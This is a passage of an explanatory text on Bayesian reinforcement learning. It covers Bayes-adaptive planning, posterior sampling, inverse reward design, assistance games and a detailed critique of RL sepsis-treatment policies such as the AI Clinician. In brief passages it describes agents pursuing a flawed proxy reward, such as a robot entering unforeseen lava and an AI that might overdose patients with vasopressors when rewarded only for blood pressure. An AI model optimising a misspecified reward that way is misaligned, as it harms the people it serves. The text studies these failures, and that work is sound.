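Here P is the average of the candidate transition models, weighted by their probabilities in b, and b' is the belief after the agent sees s'. The belief can also cover an unknown reward function, as in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026).

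This planner needs no separate rule for exploration, such as the optimistic default in R-MAX. Suppose the operator can spend the first hour measuring p, producing nothing during that time. Knowing p, they would then choose the right policy, which is worth (13.79 + 10)/2 = 11.90 on average. Discounted by an hour, that is 10.71, which is more than 10.47, so the planner measures p. If the measurement took two hours, the value would drop to 9.64 and the planner would skip the measurement. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls this approach an elegant solution to the trade-off between exploring and using what one knows.

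Without a way to measure p, the best plan for a single machine is to run it fast from the start and never change. Learning about p cannot improve this plan, because every hour the machine survives makes running fast look better, and after a breakdown there are no decisions left to make.

Revising the plan helps only if unfavorable evidence arrives while the operator can still act on it. Suppose the operator has one spare machine with the same p, which starts when the first one breaks. Running both fast is worth 14.90 on average. Running the first fast and the spare slow is worth more, 15.23, because a breakdown is evidence that p is 0.2. The Bayes-adaptive plan also depends on when the first machine breaks. It runs the spare slow if that happens within seven hours and fast otherwise, which is worth 15.34.

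*EUBRL* (2025) describes a substitute that takes less computation: plan as if the average model were true, and update the belief only between plans. For the machine, the average p is 0.125, which is above the threshold of 1/9. The planner therefore values always running fast at 9.41, less than running slow, and runs slow. The average is correct for the first hour of running fast, but a machine that survives that hour is more likely to be sturdy, so its chance of a breakdown in the second hour is only 11.9%. The average model omits this decline, and running slow gives the planner no data that would reveal it.

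### Approximating the best plan

Exact planning is rarely possible because there are too many beliefs. With two actions and two outcomes for each, there are about a million possible histories after ten hours. Keeping counts of outcomes instead of full histories helps, but Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, note that the number of possible beliefs grows exponentially with the length of the problem even in simple finite MDPs.

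*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) introduces a method that searches only the promising parts of this tree of histories. Each simulation draws one transition model from the current belief and uses it throughout. The search stores its values by history, so a simulated choice depends only on what the agent would have seen by then, not on the sampled model. With enough simulations, the result converges to the Bayes-optimal plan. On a standard maze problem, the method's average reward was 965, compared with 818 for the best earlier result. *VariBASed* (2026) combines planning from samples with neural networks that learn to represent the belief.

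Posterior sampling is simpler. It works in episodes:

1. Draw one MDP from the current belief.
2. Find the best policy for that MDP and follow it until the episode ends.
3. Update the belief with what happened, and return to step 1.

Malcolm Strens proposed this for reinforcement learning in 2000, and Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, proved that its expected regret over T steps is at most of the order of

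H · S · √(A · T),

up to logarithmic factors, for S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. The regret per step therefore shrinks towards zero.

The proof starts from the fact that, given the data so far, the sampled MDP and the true one have the same probability distribution. Their best achievable values are therefore equal on average, so the expected regret in an episode equals the expected gap between the policy's value in the sampled MDP and its value in the true one. That gap is a prediction error like the one in the simulation lemma. It depends only on states that the policy actually visits, and the data from those visits reduce it.

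With a supply of machines, posterior sampling runs each new machine fast with probability equal to the current probability that p is 0.05, which is 50% at first and 20% after a breakdown in the first hour. On a single machine with no restarts, it draws one value of p and keeps it, for an average value of 10.23. This is worse than always running fast, and Osband and colleagues note that the method does not approximate the Bayes-optimal plan. It would never spend an hour measuring p, because p is known in every MDP it samples and measuring there is pointless. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) adds that the regret bound is an average over the prior, the belief before any data, so the method can still learn slowly in particular MDPs.

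Arumugam and Griffiths implemented posterior sampling with language models. One model generates a guess about how the environment works from a written summary of the agent's beliefs, another chooses actions based on that guess, and a third updates the summary. When the agent had eight attempts to open a lock with 720 possible codes, this method explored better than other language-model agents. On a three-state problem with random transitions, it failed with GPT-4o but matched the classic posterior sampling algorithm with o1-mini. Its planning got worse again when the researchers made the problem larger.

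### Mistakes with no way back

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls a permanent breakdown a trap and explains why no algorithm can be guaranteed to avoid traps in an arbitrary environment. Suppose one machine breaks at once if the operator runs it fast, and another breaks at once if the operator runs it slow. If the operator can't tell them apart beforehand, whichever speed the operator tries first destroys one of the two. Most learning guarantees avoid the problem by assuming that there are no traps or that the learner can start again.

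Bayesian planning weighs the probability of traps against the possible gain, but it does not remove them, and its judgment is only as good as the prior. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* instead lets the agent hand some decisions to an adviser. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends guarantees for this kind of approach to infinitely many states. Its agent mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm but asks a mentor in unfamiliar situations. Under standard assumptions, both its average regret and the share of steps on which it asks go to zero.

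### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies Bayesian reasoning to rewards. It assumes that a designer picks a proxy reward because it leads to good behaviour in the training environment. The proxy is therefore evidence about what the designer wants in that environment, but only weak evidence about what the designer wants in situations they never considered.

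Let the reward of a run be a weighted sum of its features, with true weights w and proxy weights w̃. The likelihood of the proxy is

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(beta · w · φ̃),

where φ̃ is the expected feature total of an agent that pursues w̃ in the training environment. A larger beta means a more skilful designer. Bayes' rule then gives

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(beta · w · φ̃) / Z(w).

Z(w) sums the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written. Each term requires solving a planning problem, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either sample some of the proxies or substitute the likelihood from maximum-entropy IRL, treating the proxy's behaviour as if it were a set of beta demonstrations.

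In the example of the meter that counts scrap, a fast hour is truly worth either 2 or 1.2, with even odds, and the designer could have written either number. If the designer tested the reward at p = 0.2, both numbers would have led to running slow, so the choice of 2 is no evidence about which number is correct. If the test was at p = 0.05, writing 2 would have led to running fast, which is bad if the true number is 1.2. In that case, with beta = 1, the designer's choice of 2 raises the probability that 2 is correct from 50% to 87%.

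The planner then needs a way to use these probabilities. Maximising the average value would throw the uncertainty away, because value is linear in the rewards and the result is the same as planning with the average reward. (This is not so for transitions, as the average model of the machine showed.) Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw several weight vectors w₁, w₂, … from the belief and choose the run ξ that maximises

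min over i of wᵢ · φ(ξ).

Suppose the designer tested the meter's reward at p = 0.2, and the machine now has p = 0.05. With the average reward of 1.6, running fast has a value of 11.03 and looks better than running slow. But the worst-case value of running fast is 8.28, so the risk-averse planner runs slow.

A more cautious version takes the minimum separately at every step. It worked better in the tests, because a sample of weights that is wrong about one terrain can still indicate that another may be dangerous. The worst case also depends on where zero lies on each feature's scale, so the planner needs a reference point. Using the average features of the training runs as that point worked best.

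The main experiment used a grid on which a robot had to reach a target quickly while staying off grass. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps also contained 5% lava, which the designer had forgotten about. In the simplest version, the robot had a separate lava feature, whose weight had made no difference in training. In another, two sensors agreed about every terrain in training but disagreed about lava. In the hardest versions, the robot had only raw measurements of each cell and no lava feature.

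The risk-averse robot entered lava much less often than one that optimized the proxy reward as written. It did nearly as well when given raw measurements as when given separate features. Both robots did worse when a classifier trained on dirt, grass and targets first labelled each cell, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target.

The risk-averse robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. Asking the designer questions can help. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a flight-booking program whose designer forgot to penalise overnight flights, because the program never chose one in testing. The method asks the designer to choose between a few reward functions, including some that lead to poor behaviour, such as booking an overnight flight. With simulated answers, a handful of small questions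 worked better than interpreting a single proxy reward. The tests used up to a million candidate rewards, but the navigation task was only a 10 × 10 grid. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) repeats the questions as new environments appear, on a 12 × 12 grid.

### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is. Alan Fern and colleagues, and separately Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, introduced versions of the idea in the 2010s. Given a model of how the person acts, finding the assistant's best policy means solving a POMDP whose hidden state includes the person's goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses that what the assistant can infer from an action depends on the person's whole policy, including what the person would have done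 with a different goal.

Suppose an assistant runs a machine with p = 0.05 for an owner who values an hour of running fast at either 2 or 1.2, with even odds. Running fast without asking is worth 11.03 on average. Asking first is worth 11.90, so the assistant should ask if doing so reduces the total by less than 0.86. But if the owner will correct a wrong choice after an hour, running fast without asking is worth 11.77, and asking first adds only 0.12.

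*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this comparison to language-model assistants. The assistant simulates possible answers and corrections, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. On household planning tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. When users could correct its answers, it often found that asking had no benefit. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when they reasoned for longer. Language models played the users in these tests.

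*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft. The task had more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. A standard model-free method learned to build almost nothing, because its early guesses were mostly wrong and reduced its reward. *AssistanceZero* instead trains a network to predict the goal and the person's next actions, and plans with those predictions.

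With simulated players, the assistant built 26% of the house and cut the player's actions from 245 to 179. Real players rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that imitated a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. These results cover one task with a clear goal, and the assistant trained on houses similar to those in the test. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies games repeated over many rounds and defines regret for the two players' joint performance.

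### When the prior leaves out the truth

The main objection to all these methods is that Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero. Suppose the operator considers only p = 0.01 and p = 0.05, but the true value is 0.2. In fifty hours of running machines fast, ten break down. The operator becomes more than 99.9999% sure that p is 0.05 and keeps running the machines fast, and more data only increases this confidence. The guarantee for posterior sampling does not cover this case, because it is an average over MDPs drawn from the prior.

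The same thing can happen with rewards. If the assistant at p = 0.05 considers only 2 and 2.5 as possible rewards for a fast hour, running fast is best either way, so asking seems pointless. If the owner's true reward is 1.2 and they object, the assistant can only interpret the objection as a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that inverse reward design needs a prior that includes a good approximation to the true reward. If their robot had described terrain by its colour values, probably no weighted sum of those values would have been close to the true reward.

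The model of the person can also be wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues found that near-optimal simulated players built much faster than real players and predicted their actions poorly. Their best model of a player combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions.

A wider prior works well when the unknown is a single number. If every p between 0 and 1 starts out equally likely, the ten breakdowns in fifty hours give an average estimate of 0.21. Listing every reward a person might have is much harder. Mindermann and colleagues allow the true reward to be more complicated than the ones they ask about, and in their tests, questions about simple weighted sums were enough to learn rewards with hundreds of interactions between features. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use a language model to generate new hypotheses about the user's intent during the conversation. This avoids a fixed list, but the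 assistant still cannot consider an intent that the model fails to generate.

The operator could also check whether even the best candidate fits the data. At p = 0.05, ten or more breakdowns would occur in only about one of every 6,000 fifty-hour periods, so seeing that many is a strong sign that the list is incomplete. Comparing the candidates only with each other would not reveal this. But the check needs relevant data, and a robot that has never seen lava has no data about it.

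Arumugam and Griffiths ran into this problem with an agent that had 20 attempts to solve a customer's technical issue. GPT-4o supplied the prior, a list of possible causes with probabilities, which sometimes omitted the true cause. Even so, no competing agent did significantly better. The agent did far better than the others when the researchers made sure the list included the true cause, without marking it as correct, but they could do this only because they already knew what it was.

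## A medical case in which both are unknown: treating sepsis

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In septic shock, the most severe form, blood pressure stays dangerously low. Doctors raise it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that constrict the blood vessels. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, more than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital, and the right balance between the two treatments is still in dispute.

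In sepsis treatment, neither the transition model nor the reward function is known. Experimenting freely on patients would be unethical, so researchers have mostly worked from hospital records.

### From hospital records to a policy

The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They used 17,083 intensive-care admissions from MIMIC-III, a database from a Boston teaching hospital, training on 80% of them and using the rest to choose between models. They ran the final test on 79,073 admissions from a separate database, eRI, which covered 128 intensive-care units across the United States.

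| Part of the MDP | How the researchers built it |
|---|---|
| States | 48 variables for each four-hour period, grouped by similarity into 750 clusters, plus death and discharge |
| Actions | Five dose levels of fluid times five of vasopressor, which makes 25 |
| Transitions | Counts from the training data, without transitions seen fewer than five times |
| Reward | +100 at the end if the patient was alive after 90 days, −100 if not, and nothing before that |
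| Discount factor | 0.99 for each four-hour step |

Policy iteration then found the best policy for this estimated MDP. The training data contained roughly 200,000 transitions for 18,750 combinations of state and action, an average of about ten each.

The clusters depend on the sample and on a random starting point, so the researchers built 500 models and kept the policy with the highest lower confidence limit on its value. On eRI, the policy's estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. It recommended less fluid on average than the doctors gave and more vasopressor, which patients would have received 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

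The estimate of 84.5 is suspiciously good. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give a rough way to convert values into mortality. If a share m of patients die and records last about 14 steps, the value is about

0.99¹⁴ · 100 · (1 − 2m).

The doctors' 56.9 then corresponds to a mortality of 17%, close to the 16.4% of eRI patients who died in hospital. The AI Clinician's 84.5 corresponds to 1.4%, which would mean preventing about nine deaths in ten, and better doses of two common treatments are very unlikely to do that.

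### A reward for survival alone

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, object that the reward reflects only survival at 90 days, although vasopressors change blood pressure almost at once. They argue that the program therefore cannot learn how doses relate to blood pressure, and may give vasopressors to patients whose pressure is normal.

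They built their own version from 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. For one patient, this model recommended no treatment for hours while the patient's blood pressure was below the usual target. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that this was a different model trained on different patients, and that one hand-picked case proves little.

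They also defended the reward itself. Treatments that improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels can worsen long-term survival, so rewarding those measures could do harm. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, agree that an AI with a reward only for blood pressure might overdose patients with vasopressors. (Three of the AI Clinician's developers are also authors of the guidelines.)

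Survival is the better goal but an incomplete one, since this reward treats a survivor with permanent organ damage the same as one who recovers fully. It also gives the learner only one number for a whole series of decisions. The eRI records did not include survival at 90 days, so the final test used survival in hospital instead.

### Confounding

Doctors may choose treatments based on things the database doesn't contain, such as how ill a patient looks. If those things also affect survival, the data mix the effect of a treatment with the doctors' reasons for giving it, a problem called confounding.

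Suppose 200 patients have the same recorded state, but doctors can see that half of them are in worse condition. A drug lowers the risk of death from 60% to 50% in the worse half, and from 10% to 5% in the better half. Doctors mostly give it to the patients who look worse:

| Patients | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Worse condition | 40 of 80 | 12 of 20 |
| Better condition | 1 of 20 | 8 of 80 |
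| Everyone in the recorded state | 41 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

The drug helps both groups, but a transition model built by counting implies that it doubles the risk of death, from 20% to 41%. The true risk is 27.5% if everyone receives the drug and 35% if nobody does. More data would make the model's estimates more precise but no closer to the true values.

Gottesman and colleagues saw something similar when they trained their own policies on MIMIC-III. The policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Most of these patients receive aggressive treatment, and many die anyway. The algorithm had no data on what happens when such patients go untreated, so it rated an option doctors rarely try as potentially better.

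Komorowski and colleagues tested their transition model by simulating 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy. Predicted mortality was 22.47%, and actual mortality was 22.5%. But a confounded model can pass this test. In the drug example, the confounded model correctly predicts 61 deaths among the 200 patients if doctors keep treating half of them as before. Its predictions fail when the policy changes, and the purpose of the model is to predict the effects of such changes.

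A program can also lose information when it compresses a patient's history into a state. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 clusters and learned a policy, then repeated this from different random starting points. The new policies matched the first policy's treatment only 26% of the time. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%. Choosing among the 25 treatments at random would give 4% agreement.

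Jeter and colleagues criticise the four-hour periods too. A patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover after a vasopressor within one period, so the patient looks in the data like someone with normal pressure who received the drug. Komorowski and colleagues accept that four hours is coarse and call it a compromise with the available data.

Choosing which patients to include can also introduce bias. The AI Clinician's developers wanted to leave out patients whose doctors had given up on treatment, because those decisions no longer aimed at survival. They therefore excluded patients whose vasopressors had been stopped and who died within a day of the end of the data. This rule could also remove patients who died because stopping the drug was a mistake, while keeping those who survived the same mistake. Stopping would then look safer than it is.

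### Evaluating a policy on other people's decisions

Estimating a policy's value from data that a different policy produced is called off-policy evaluation. The usual method, importance weighting, multiplies each patient's return by

w = Π π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ),

where π is the new policy, π_b is the doctors' policy and the product runs over all the steps. Patients count more if the new policy would have been more likely than the doctors to make the same decisions. The transition probabilities cancel, as they do in policy gradient methods, so no transition model is necessary.

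For example, suppose 3,855 operators each run a machine for ten hours and toss a coin every hour to choose between fast and slow. To evaluate a policy of always running slow, we multiply a record's weight by 1/0.5 = 2 for each slow hour and by 0 for each fast hour. Only records with ten slow hours count, each with a weight of 2^10 = 1,024, and there will be only about four of them.

At gamma = 0.9, ten slow hours are worth 6.51. The weighted returns average 3.46 over all 3,855 records if two records match, and 10.38 if six match. Weighted importance sampling, the method used for the AI Clinician, reduces this noise by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. Here it gives exactly 6.51 if at least one record matches. In general it has some bias, and the estimate still depends on very few records.

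Gottesman and colleagues also had 3,855 patients in their test data. They counted how many had a weight above zero, which they call the effective sample size:

| Policy | Patients who count | Their average stay, in four-hour steps |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' most common choice in each state | 167 | 6 |
| Learned policy | 25 | 3.7 |

The average stay for all patients was 13 steps. The learned policy was a different policy from the AI Clinician, but it came from the same database and also used 750 states and 25 treatments.

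The patients who count toward the estimate can also be unusually healthy. In one of Gottesman and colleagues' tests, never giving fluids or vasopressors appeared to be the best policy, because the estimate used only patients who had received neither. Jeter and colleagues noticed a similar result in the AI Clinician paper, where giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models. They argue that the method is unfair to doctors, since patients who die despite good care lower the doctors' score but don't count toward the AI's if it would have treated them differently.

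Komorowski and colleagues replied that the AI Clinician does not benefit in this way, because it prescribes more vasopressors than doctors do. They are right that it is very different from a policy of no drugs. But the no-drug result shows that the evaluation method can give a bad policy a high score, and prescribing more vasopressors does not rule out some other bias in which patients count toward the AI Clinician's score.

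The AI Clinician's developers avoided weights of exactly zero by assuming that the policy would choose its recommended treatment 99% of the time and each of the other 24 about 0.04% of the time. If doctors choose the recommended treatment and an alternative equally often, giving the alternative once makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than giving the recommended treatment would. All patients now count, but a few can still dominate the result. The confidence intervals came from resampling the same patients, which doesn't add the missing evidence.

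The developers also pointed out that they had restricted the policy to treatments doctors use fairly often. Doctors chose the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, and 5% of the time or less in the other 237. Even 5% is low for evaluating a sequence of treatments. If doctors choose each recommended treatment 5% of the time, only about one patient in 8,000 will match three recommendations in a row.

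Importance weighting doesn't remove confounding either. In the drug example, it would estimate 20% mortality for a policy of never giving the drug, instead of the correct 35%, because the weights use only the recorded state.

The other evidence for the AI Clinician was the low mortality among patients whose doses matched its recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues made the same comparison for a random policy and a no-treatment policy, and found much the same pattern. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often. Most dose levels are also small compared with the largest doses, so almost any policy appears to match the patients who received little treatment.

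### Later methods and clinical trials

Later studies have tried other rewards. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) uses inverse reinforcement learning to build a reward that combines factors linked to death with indicators from treatment guidelines. *Learning to Treat Hypotensive Episodes in Sepsis Patients* (Jeter, Lehman and colleagues) focuses on the narrower problem of treating low blood pressure.

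Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, applied conservative Q-learning to steroid doses. This method lowers the estimated values of actions that the data do not support. It guards against overestimating treatments that doctors rarely use, but not against confounding. In the drug example, half the patients received the drug, so neither option is rare and the method would not correct for the confounding.

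Gottesman and colleagues recommend staying close to what doctors already do as a simple safety constraint. They also suggest offering doctors several options instead of one. Both changes increase the effective sample size, but they make it harder to discover a treatment strategy very different from current practice.

A larger study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), examined when to add a second drug, vasopressin, for patients already receiving the vasopressor norepinephrine. It used records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals. Its model recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while doctors had given it to 31%, and recommended starting it at a lower norepinephrine dose than doctors had. Patients whose treatment agreed with the model had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital, after adjustment for recorded differences between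 patients. In a summary for the website JournalFeed, Lesnick called the study interesting but not enough to change his practice.

A randomised trial has since found that starting vasopressin earlier improved neither mortality nor other outcomes, according to *Septischer Schock* (2026) in the German medical journal Deutsches Ärzteblatt. Confounding could explain why the hospital records looked more promising. But the trial compared earlier with later treatment, so it is weaker evidence about whether the model can identify which patients would benefit.

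As of December 2026, no published trial appears to have assigned sepsis patients to a learned treatment policy and measured their survival. The review *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* says that such policies need prospective evaluation before hospitals use them. The AI Clinician's developers said the same in 2019, when they called their system "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

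Researchers have begun to study how doctors would use the advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) scored critical-care physicians' choices on patient cases against expert ratings. It separated choices that followed a plan the AI had mentioned from choices of a neighbouring dose or anything else. In a hospital, the policy that affects patients would be what doctors do after seeing the advice, which may differ from both their old policy and the one the program learned.
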